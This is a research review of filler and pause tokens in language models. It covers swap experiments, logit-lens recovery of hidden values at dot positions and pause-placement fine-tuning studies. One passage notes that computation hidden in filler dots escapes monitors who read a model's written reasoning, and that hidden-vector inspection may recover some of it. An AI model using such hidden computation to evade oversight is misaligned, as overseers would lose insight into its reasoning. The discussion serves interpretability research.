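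With 100 dots, the swap raised the second question's answer from 96th place to 11th among the possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13 percent of 500 pairs. On the equations, the corresponding answer rose from 236th place to 15th. The swap changed the model's answer in 35 percent of pairs, but the model switched fully to the other question's answer in only 6 percent.

This is much stronger evidence than a higher score that the model computes something at the extra positions. The model moves towards the answer to the other question, so the dot positions must have held information specific to that question. A familiar format or a general shift in attention can't explain the move, because both prompts have the same dots in the same places.

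Damage from the swap itself doesn't explain the effect well either. For sums of two facts, the researchers swapped only the 12 of 53 positions where the logit lens had often found the first number. This produced 93 percent of the effect of swapping all 53. Swapping the other 41 had little effect, and the model never switched fully to the other answer.

The swaps don't show how much of the accuracy gain comes from the stored values. The model can solve many of these problems without filler, and it might store useful values at the dots while gaining accuracy partly for another reason. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the dots from attending to the question in Qwen3-235B, and doing the same in DeepSeek V3 would help measure how much the stored values contribute.

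### Recovering the hidden values

Using the logit lens this way requires knowing which value to look for, but *Reading Between the Dots* also describes a method that doesn't. It applies the lens to every filler position in the second half of the network's layers and subtracts each token's average probability across questions to remove tokens that appear regardless of the question. It then adds up the remaining scores and keeps the 50 highest-scoring tokens. A second language model, which isn't given the question or the answer, guesses from this list what the first model was computing.

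| Values recovered (%), correct answers only | Among the top two tokens | Among the second model's top two guesses |
|---|---|---|
| One fact, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8 | 94.3 |
| Both facts, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2 | 82.3 |
| Both facts, Kimi K2 | 74.1 | 90.0 |
| Unstated name, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9 | 92.7 |
| Unstated name, Kimi K2 | 62.4 | 90.2 |
| Middle value of the equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1 | 82.6 |

The second model relies partly on context. Its success rate on the lists for DeepSeek V3's two-fact sums fell from 82.3 to 36.4 percent when the researchers removed everything but numbers, because it could no longer use tokens such as the names of elements. It almost never found the right values when given the list from a different question, so the lists contain information about the particular question. However, the first column is the fairer measure of how directly the hidden vectors reveal the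 numbers.

People who monitor AI systems by reading their written reasoning would miss this computation, because the dots look the same whatever the model computes. The recovery method suggests that inspecting hidden vectors could reveal some of it, though so far only for simple tasks in which the model has no reason to hide anything.

### Possible explanations

Model size may explain why some large models benefit from filler tokens without pause training. DeepSeek V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, 27 times as many as the larger 2023 pause model has in total. But size alone is not enough, because Qwen 3 480B gained little and GLM-5 showed no significant gain on either of its tasks. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, but newer models differ from them in data and training methods as well as size, so comparing them doesn't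 isolate the effect of size. Testing that effect properly would require training models of several sizes on the same data, which none of these studies did.

Another possibility is that models learn to use filler when reinforcement learning trains them to produce long chains of thought. According to *Reading Between the Dots*, neither DeepSeek V3 nor Kimi K2 had such training, so it isn't necessary for using filler. It doesn't seem to add much either, since Kimi K2.5, a later model with this training, gained 9 points from filler on sums of two facts, compared with 8 for Kimi K2. This evidence doesn't rule out a weaker version of the idea, that models learn to use filler from long written solutions in their ordinary training text.

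That text also contains passages that resemble filler, such as rows of dots in tables of contents, numbered lists and repeated legal notices. The next token in these passages is easy to predict, so a model could learn to use those positions to prepare for later text, though this is conjecture. The poor results with scrambled filler are consistent with this explanation, since numbers and letters usually appear in order, but scrambled sequences may simply distract the model. Opus 4.5 improved on nested arithmetic even with random tokens as filler.

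The model may also learn how to use the filler from the solved examples in the prompt. In Qwen3-235B, filler made of random numbers or the digits of pi lowered multiplication accuracy when the prompt had no examples but raised it when there were ten. Examples can't be the full explanation, because the 2023 tests of GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 also included examples.

Baherwani and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-235B to benefit from filler tokens, but neither reinforcement learning nor supervised fine-tuning produced a benefit that lasted when they tested the model afterwards. This agrees with the 2023 finding that a short stage of later training often fails to teach a model to use extra positions, even though other models seem to have picked up the ability during ordinary training.

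Nobody outside the companies can check what that ordinary training included. The developers of Claude and Gemini don't publish their training data, so they could have deliberately trained the models with filler or pauses. Outsiders can examine what DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 compute because their weights are published, but they can't determine from the weights what text the models learned from.

### What this changes about the 2023 result

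If these models were indeed pretrained without pause tokens, then pause-pretraining isn't necessary for using extra positions, and Goyal and colleagues' conclusion that it is crucial applies only to small models with short fine-tuning. Their 2023 measurements of an ordinary 1B model still stand, since results from models hundreds of times larger don't contradict them.

The new results leave open whether pause-pretraining would help a large model. Filler helps these models on only some tasks, the best kind of filler varies by model, and the wrong kind can seriously hurt performance. In one test, filler made of animal names cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score from 90.6 percent to almost zero because the model stopped giving short answers. Pretraining with a dedicated pause token might make the benefit larger and more reliable, but testing this would require pretraining two large models,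 one with pauses and one without.

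## Pause placement when fine-tuning an ordinary model

Many groups that can't afford to repeat a model's pretraining can still fine-tune one. In 2025 and 2026, several groups fine-tuned ordinary pretrained models and changed where the pauses go. The 2023 fine-tuning runs had put all the pauses in one block after the prompt, which gave small and uneven gains without pause-pretraining. Most of the newer methods spread the pauses through the question or the answer.

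### Pauses before unlikely tokens

*Learning to Insert [PAUSE] Tokens for Better Reasoning* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) presents Dynamic Inserting Tokens Training (DIT), a method that puts pauses where the model is least confident. The model first reads each training question with its correct answer, and the researchers record the log-likelihood of every token (the logarithm of the probability the model gave it). They then insert pauses where the log-likelihood is lowest and fine-tune the model on the altered text.

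In tests on models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, the largest reported gains were 4.7 points on GSM8K, 3.2 on the algebra problems of AQuA and 3.4 on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. The typical gain was smaller.

A token can be unlikely because finding it takes a calculation, or because many other words would have done as well. Kim and colleagues, who independently re-ran DIT in 2026, give an example in which the solution rounds three numbers and adds them. DIT put one of its seven pauses just before the final sum, but it put others before "First", "let's" and "final", where there is nothing to calculate. The rule also requires the correct answer, so it can't be used to place pauses in a new answer at inference.

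### Learned tokens throughout the text

The results in *Enhancing Latent Computation in Transformers with Latent Tokens* seem to favour spreading the tokens out. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B scored 5.5 points higher with four "latent tokens" for every eight ordinary ones, in both the question and the answer, than with sixteen pauses after the question. But the researchers froze the network and trained only the vectors of the added tokens, so the network could not learn to do anything new at the pauses. This was closer to prompt tuning than to pause-fine-tuning. The pauses also added almost nothing, as the model scored 49.8 with them and the original model scored 49.2 with eight solved problems in its prompt.

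The researchers also tried placing sixteen learned tokens before the question, and the model scored 54.4. Under a causal mask, those tokens cannot attend to the question, so they can only act as general instructions. This setup still gained 4.6 of the 5.5 points that separate latent tokens from pauses. Most of that advantage therefore does not require processing the question at the added positions.

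Placement had a much larger effect in a synthetic task in the same paper. The model reads a list of variables with their values and has to add two of them. The researchers trained on lists of 5 to 14 variables and tested on lists of 50 to 69. Accuracy was 72 percent with two latent tokens before each comma, 28 percent with twenty at the start and 23 percent with twenty at the end. They chose twenty to match the average number of latent tokens added in training. But a test list of 50 variables has about 100 latent tokens before its commas, so the comma version also had about five times as many latent tokens as the other two.

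### Paragraphs and sentences

*Pause-Tuning for Long-Context Comprehension* (Begin, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) puts a pause after every paragraph, in both fine-tuning and testing, to help models find a fact hidden in a text of up to 128,000 tokens. Averaged over eight text lengths, the score for the answers, on a scale from 1 to 10, rose by 10.6 percent for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and by 3.6 percent for one with 8 billion.

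The smaller model's average gain comes entirely from texts of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. Its score on the other six lengths fell by about 1 percent on average. To separate the effect of pauses from that of fine-tuning, Begin and colleagues also fine-tuned the 8B model without pauses. That version scored 5.6 on texts of 1,000 tokens, where the original model scored a perfect 10. Because fine-tuning damaged this control so badly, it is a poor baseline for measuring what the pauses contributed.

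In *Think in Sentences*, Liu, Li and Xu (2026) put their tokens at the ends of sentences. They also train the model to predict these tokens, according to Kim and colleagues, so the model can learn to write them itself.

### New tokens with a target

These methods leave the model to learn what to compute at the added tokens. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, give it much more guidance. They add new tokens to an instruction-tuned model and train it to generate a short sequence of them in place of written reasoning. The tokens start with random embeddings, so at first the model has not yet learned to use them.

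To overcome this, Ramji and colleagues train the model on sequences containing the question, written reasoning, new tokens and answer, in that order. The new tokens can attend to the written reasoning but the answer cannot, so information from the reasoning can reach the answer only through the vectors at the new tokens. They then remove the written reasoning and train the model to produce the new tokens from the question alone. They alternate these two stages several times and finish with reinforcement learning.

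The resulting models performed about as well as models that reason in words, with up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens. The model chooses each new token from many, so the token, unlike a pause, depends on what the model has computed so far. The sequence therefore adds depth as well as width, so the result doesn't show that plain pauses would work equally well. But it agrees with Pfau and colleagues' finding that worked solutions can teach a network to use positions it would otherwise ignore.

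### Pauses between reasoning steps

Kim and colleagues propose that pauses can improve fine-tuning even if the model never learns to compute anything at them. Their method, masked boundary pause fine-tuning, inserts one pause at the start of each reasoning step or line of code and excludes pause predictions from the loss. For mathematics, they used about 83,000 worked solutions with an average of 16 pauses each.

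The benchmark tests almost certainly ran without pauses. Kim and colleagues don't state this when describing the tests, but they write that the effects they study occur even without pauses at inference. A model trained with masking doesn't learn to write pauses, and they describe no procedure for inserting them as it generates text. If the tests had no pauses, the model had no extra positions at inference, and any gain must come from how the pauses changed its weights during training.

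### How a pause changes the training signal

Monea and colleagues give a useful way to describe this change. They split the gradient at each position into two parts:

gradient at position i = gradient from the prediction made at i + gradients from all later predictions.

The first part trains the vector at position i to predict the next token. The second trains it to hold information that later positions can use.

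Suppose a solution contains "Tom has 12 apples. He buys 3 more." with a pause token, masked in the loss, after the first full stop. The model predicts "He" from the pause, so training shapes the representation at the full stop only through later predictions, which may improve if that representation includes the result so far, 12.

Without masking, the model would have to predict the pause from the full stop. If a pause follows every step, this prediction is easy and should soon produce very little gradient. That would explain why masking made almost no difference when Kim and colleagues used a probe to read the current step's answer from the full stop.

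Before any fine-tuning, that probe succeeded 18.2 percent of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning made the full stop less informative, lowering the rate to 13.3 percent, while fine-tuning with masked pauses raised it to 28.2 percent. The probe recovered the answer to the next step, which the model had not yet written, less often. It succeeded 10.4 percent of the time after fine-tuning with masked pauses, 6.2 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 7.5 percent in the original model. These results support the idea that a pause lets the preceding token store more information, though a probe can't show whether the model uses that information.

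### Keeping what the model already knew

Kim and colleagues also propose that masked pauses protect what a model learned earlier. To test this, they trained a small transformer on chains of numbers. Each step multiplies the previous number by one fixed number, adds another, and takes the remainder after division by 37. The multipliers and additions differ between tasks and can change from step to step. For example, multiplying 5 by 3 and adding 4 gives 19, then multiplying 19 by 10 and adding 2 gives 192, which leaves a remainder of 7.

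The network first learned one task almost perfectly. The researchers then trained copies of it on a second task for 2,000 steps, either with no pauses or with a masked pause after every number. The two versions learned the second task equally well, but the loss on the first task rose to about 6 without pauses and about 1.5 with them, over eight runs.

Guessing evenly among the 37 possible numbers would give a loss of 3.6. The network trained without pauses did worse than that because it was confidently wrong, typically giving the correct number a probability of only 0.25 percent. The network trained with pauses still gave it about 22 percent.

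The size of this advantage is uncertain. When Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment as the start of a longer series, the loss on the first task was about twice as high without pauses as with them (5.8 versus 2.7), rather than four times as high. After two more tasks, it was 8.8 without pauses and 6.0 with them. Pauses helped in all eight runs at every stage, but by the end both versions were much worse than guessing.

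The difference may also have a simpler cause than better protection of the weights. The researchers tested the first task without pauses, but tested the pause-trained network on the second task with them. The network could have treated the pause as a label for the second task and kept the old rule for sequences without one. Testing the second task without pauses would show whether the network had learned the new rule in general or only for sequences with pauses. This matters for the benchmarks, where the model must apply what it learned from text with pauses to text that probably has none.

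### The retention theorem

Kim and colleagues also prove a theorem about when masked pauses protect old predictions. It applies to a set of old texts without pauses. For each prediction in these texts, the margin is the difference between the two highest scores that the model converts into token probabilities. If new training moves every score by at most δ, the top token's score can fall by at most δ and a rival's can rise by at most δ, so the top token stays on top if its margin is greater than 2δ. For example, if the two highest scores are 9 and 6, the margin is 3, and the top token stays on top if every score moves by less than 1.5.

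For small changes to the weights, the theorem gives an upper limit D on how far ordinary fine-tuning moves the old scores. The corresponding limit with masked pauses is β × D, where

β = κ × (λ + ν / I).

- κ is the amount of updating that pause training needs to fit the new task, relative to ordinary fine-tuning.
- λ measures how much training at the pause changes the weights in the same directions as training at the token before it would.
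- ν measures how much the rest of that change could disturb the old predictions.
- I measures how much ordinary fine-tuning could disturb them.

If κ is 1.2, λ is 0.4 and ν / I is 0.1, then β is 0.6. Old top tokens are then safe if their margin is above 1.2 D, compared with 2 D in ordinary fine-tuning. Without masking, the limit has an extra term, because predicting the pause directly trains the token before it.

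The theorem's guarantee is stronger for pauses whenever β is below 1, but Kim and colleagues don't measure β in any of their models. They argue that it should be low at the boundaries between steps, because the previous thought is complete there and the pause is less likely to copy the state of the token before it. Even a β below 1 would not prove that pauses retain more, since ordinary fine-tuning may do much better than its guarantee. The theorem also assumes small changes to the weights, which is unlikely to hold in the number-chain experiment, where the loss on the first task rose from near zero to about 6.

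### Comparing the placements

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B with the same number of pauses in different places. AMC23, one of the five mathematics tests, has only 40 problems, so the table also shows the average without it.

| Pauses in fine-tuning | Mathematics, five tests | Mathematics without AMC23 | Code, four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 57.3 | 65.2 |
| After the prompt | 50.5 | 55.7 | 66.6 |
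| At random places in the answer | 49.7 | 57.1 | 65.3 |
| Before unlikely tokens (DIT) | 46.4 | 50.5 | 66.9 |
| At step boundaries | 53.9 | 57.9 | 67.7 |
| At step boundaries, not masked | 51.3 | 57.2 | 64.9 |

Placing pauses at step boundaries gave the best average in both subjects, but the lead in mathematics depends on a few problems. The model trained with these pauses solved 15 of the 40 AMC23 problems, and the model trained without pauses solved 11. Those four extra problems account for 2.0 of the 2.5 points gained in the mathematics average. The average gain on the other four tests is only 0.6 points, and the score on one of them, MATH500, fell by 2.4 points.

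Scores also vary between evaluations by more than that. In a later analysis of the same model, Kim and colleagues again compare masked boundary pauses with ordinary fine-tuning and find a GSM8K gain of 2.1 points instead of 0.6.

Results from other models give the method better support.

| Gain from boundary pauses over ordinary fine-tuning | Mathematics, five tests | Without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
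| Qwen3 1.7B | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.3 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.3 | 2.9 |

All six gains remain positive when AMC23 is excluded. The models share the same tests and training data, so the six results are not independent, but luck alone is unlikely to explain such consistency. The gain is probably real, though for most of these models it is smaller than the headline averages suggest.

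The ranking of placements is much less certain. On Qwen3-8B, pauses after the prompt did best, averaging 67.1 on the five mathematics tests, compared with 66.1 for pauses at step boundaries and 64.5 for no pauses. With AMC23 excluded from the average, DIT did best. Kim and colleagues trained their 8B models with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a network and leaves its original weights fixed, so the training method, as well as the model's size, may explain the different ranking.

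The comparison may also put some placements at a disadvantage. In the 2023 experiments, models fine-tuned with pauses after the prompt did worse than ordinary models when the pauses were missing at inference. If Kim and colleagues tested every version without pauses, that could explain the low mathematics score for pauses after the prompt.

A similar problem could explain DIT's result on GSM8K, where Qwen3-1.7B scored 65.1 before fine-tuning, 82.4 after ordinary fine-tuning and only 68.0 with DIT. DIT trains the model to predict the most difficult tokens from the pauses before them, and the loss excludes predictions made from the ordinary tokens before those pauses. If the pauses are missing in the test, the model has to make its hardest predictions from positions that were never directly trained to make them. Missing pauses should do less harm at step boundaries, since a pretrained model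 can already begin a new step in many reasonable ways. This possible explanation would reconcile DIT's lower score with the gains that Kim, Kim and Thorne reported on the same test. Running each model with and without its pauses would test it.

### Evidence for retention in the larger models

Kim and colleagues also tested Qwen3-1.7B on five sets of general questions after fine-tuning it on mathematics. The average score was 46.0 before fine-tuning, 47.1 after ordinary fine-tuning and 50.2 after fine-tuning with boundary pauses. They take this as evidence that pauses preserve what the model learned in pretraining, though retention alone can't explain a score above the original model's.

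Step boundaries don't seem necessary for this improvement. Pauses at random places in the answer scored 49.9, compared with 49.1 for DIT and 47.9 for pauses after the prompt. This fits the account based on gradients, because each separate pause within an answer takes over one prediction from an ordinary token, while a block of pauses after the prompt takes over only the prediction of the answer's first token.

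The improvement did not extend to the larger Qwen models or the two smaller Llama models. In all four, boundary pauses lowered the average on the general questions by up to 1.0 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The Llama models are the more relevant test, because fine-tuning did make them worse on these questions. The 3B model fell from 52.7 to 49.8 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 49.5 with pauses. Pauses improved mathematics in these models but did not protect general abilities.

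On mathematics itself, about three quarters of Qwen3-1.7B's gain over ordinary fine-tuning came from solving problems the original model had got wrong, and the rest came from still solving problems it had got right. With boundary pauses, the model solved 41.1 percent of the problems the original had got wrong, compared with 38.2 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. It solved 90.0 percent of the problems the original had got right, compared with 89.2 percent.

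The best evidence that boundary pauses preserve some of a real language model's original variety comes from Kim and colleagues, who measured the entropy of its next-token probabilities. Entropy is higher when probability is spread over more continuations. At step boundaries on GSM8K, it was 0.50 in the original model, 0.28 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.37 after fine-tuning with boundary pauses. Over all tokens, it was about 0.19 in both fine-tuned models. The pauses thus preserved some variety specifically at the positions where they had removed the direct training signal. This is expected from the method's design and doesn't by itself explain why accuracy improved.

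### Pauses only in the update

Kim and colleagues also added pauses to reinforcement learning, in an experiment that separates training from inference more clearly. They used GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The model generated all its answers without pauses, and the researchers inserted pauses at step boundaries only afterwards, when computing the weight updates.

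Reward rose faster with pauses in both models tested. Compared with GRPO without pauses, average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 1.3 points higher for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.4 points higher for Qwen3-4B. These averages again depend heavily on AMC23. Without it, the smaller model's gain is 0.9 points, and the larger model scores 2.0 points lower with pauses than without them, mainly because of a 6.3-point loss on Minerva, a set of 272 science problems. The faster learning shows that pauses can affect training even when the model never writes or reads one while answering, but it is uncertain whether they make the final model better.

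### Does the state-prediction separation hypothesis support this account?

Monea and colleagues hypothesize that prediction and storage interfere when one vector does both (the state-prediction separation hypothesis). Kim and colleagues' account starts from the same conflict.

One control in Monea and colleagues' pretraining experiments shows how much of the benefit comes from separating prediction from storage. Like their main version, it adds a token after every real one and does the same amount of computation, but later positions attend mainly to the added tokens, which therefore have to both predict and store. In the smallest model, the control lowered validation loss by 0.021 and the main version lowered it by 0.042. In the largest, the reductions were 0.048 and 0.068. The extra computation therefore accounts for half of the benefit in the smallest model and about 70 percent in the largest,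 and the separation accounts for the rest.

This supports the idea that the two jobs compete, which makes it more plausible that a pause frees the preceding token to store more. It doesn't support the claim that pauses help when they appear only in training, because Monea and colleagues also use the inserted token at inference, and Langford and colleagues keep their separate prediction step. If the pauses are removed after training, the full stop must again predict and store at once. The hypothesis alone suggests that this would hurt the model, so the gains Kim and colleagues report need a further explanation.

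A simpler experiment could test whether their method needs pauses. Researchers could fine-tune a model on ordinary solutions and leave the first token of each step out of the loss. As with a masked pause, the model would not be trained to predict anything at the full stop, but the text would contain no new token or extra positions. If accuracy rose as much as it does with boundary pauses, the benefit would come from the missing training signal. If it didn't, the pause itself would have to contribute something, perhaps by letting the model learn to predict the start of the next step at the pause instead of at the full stop.
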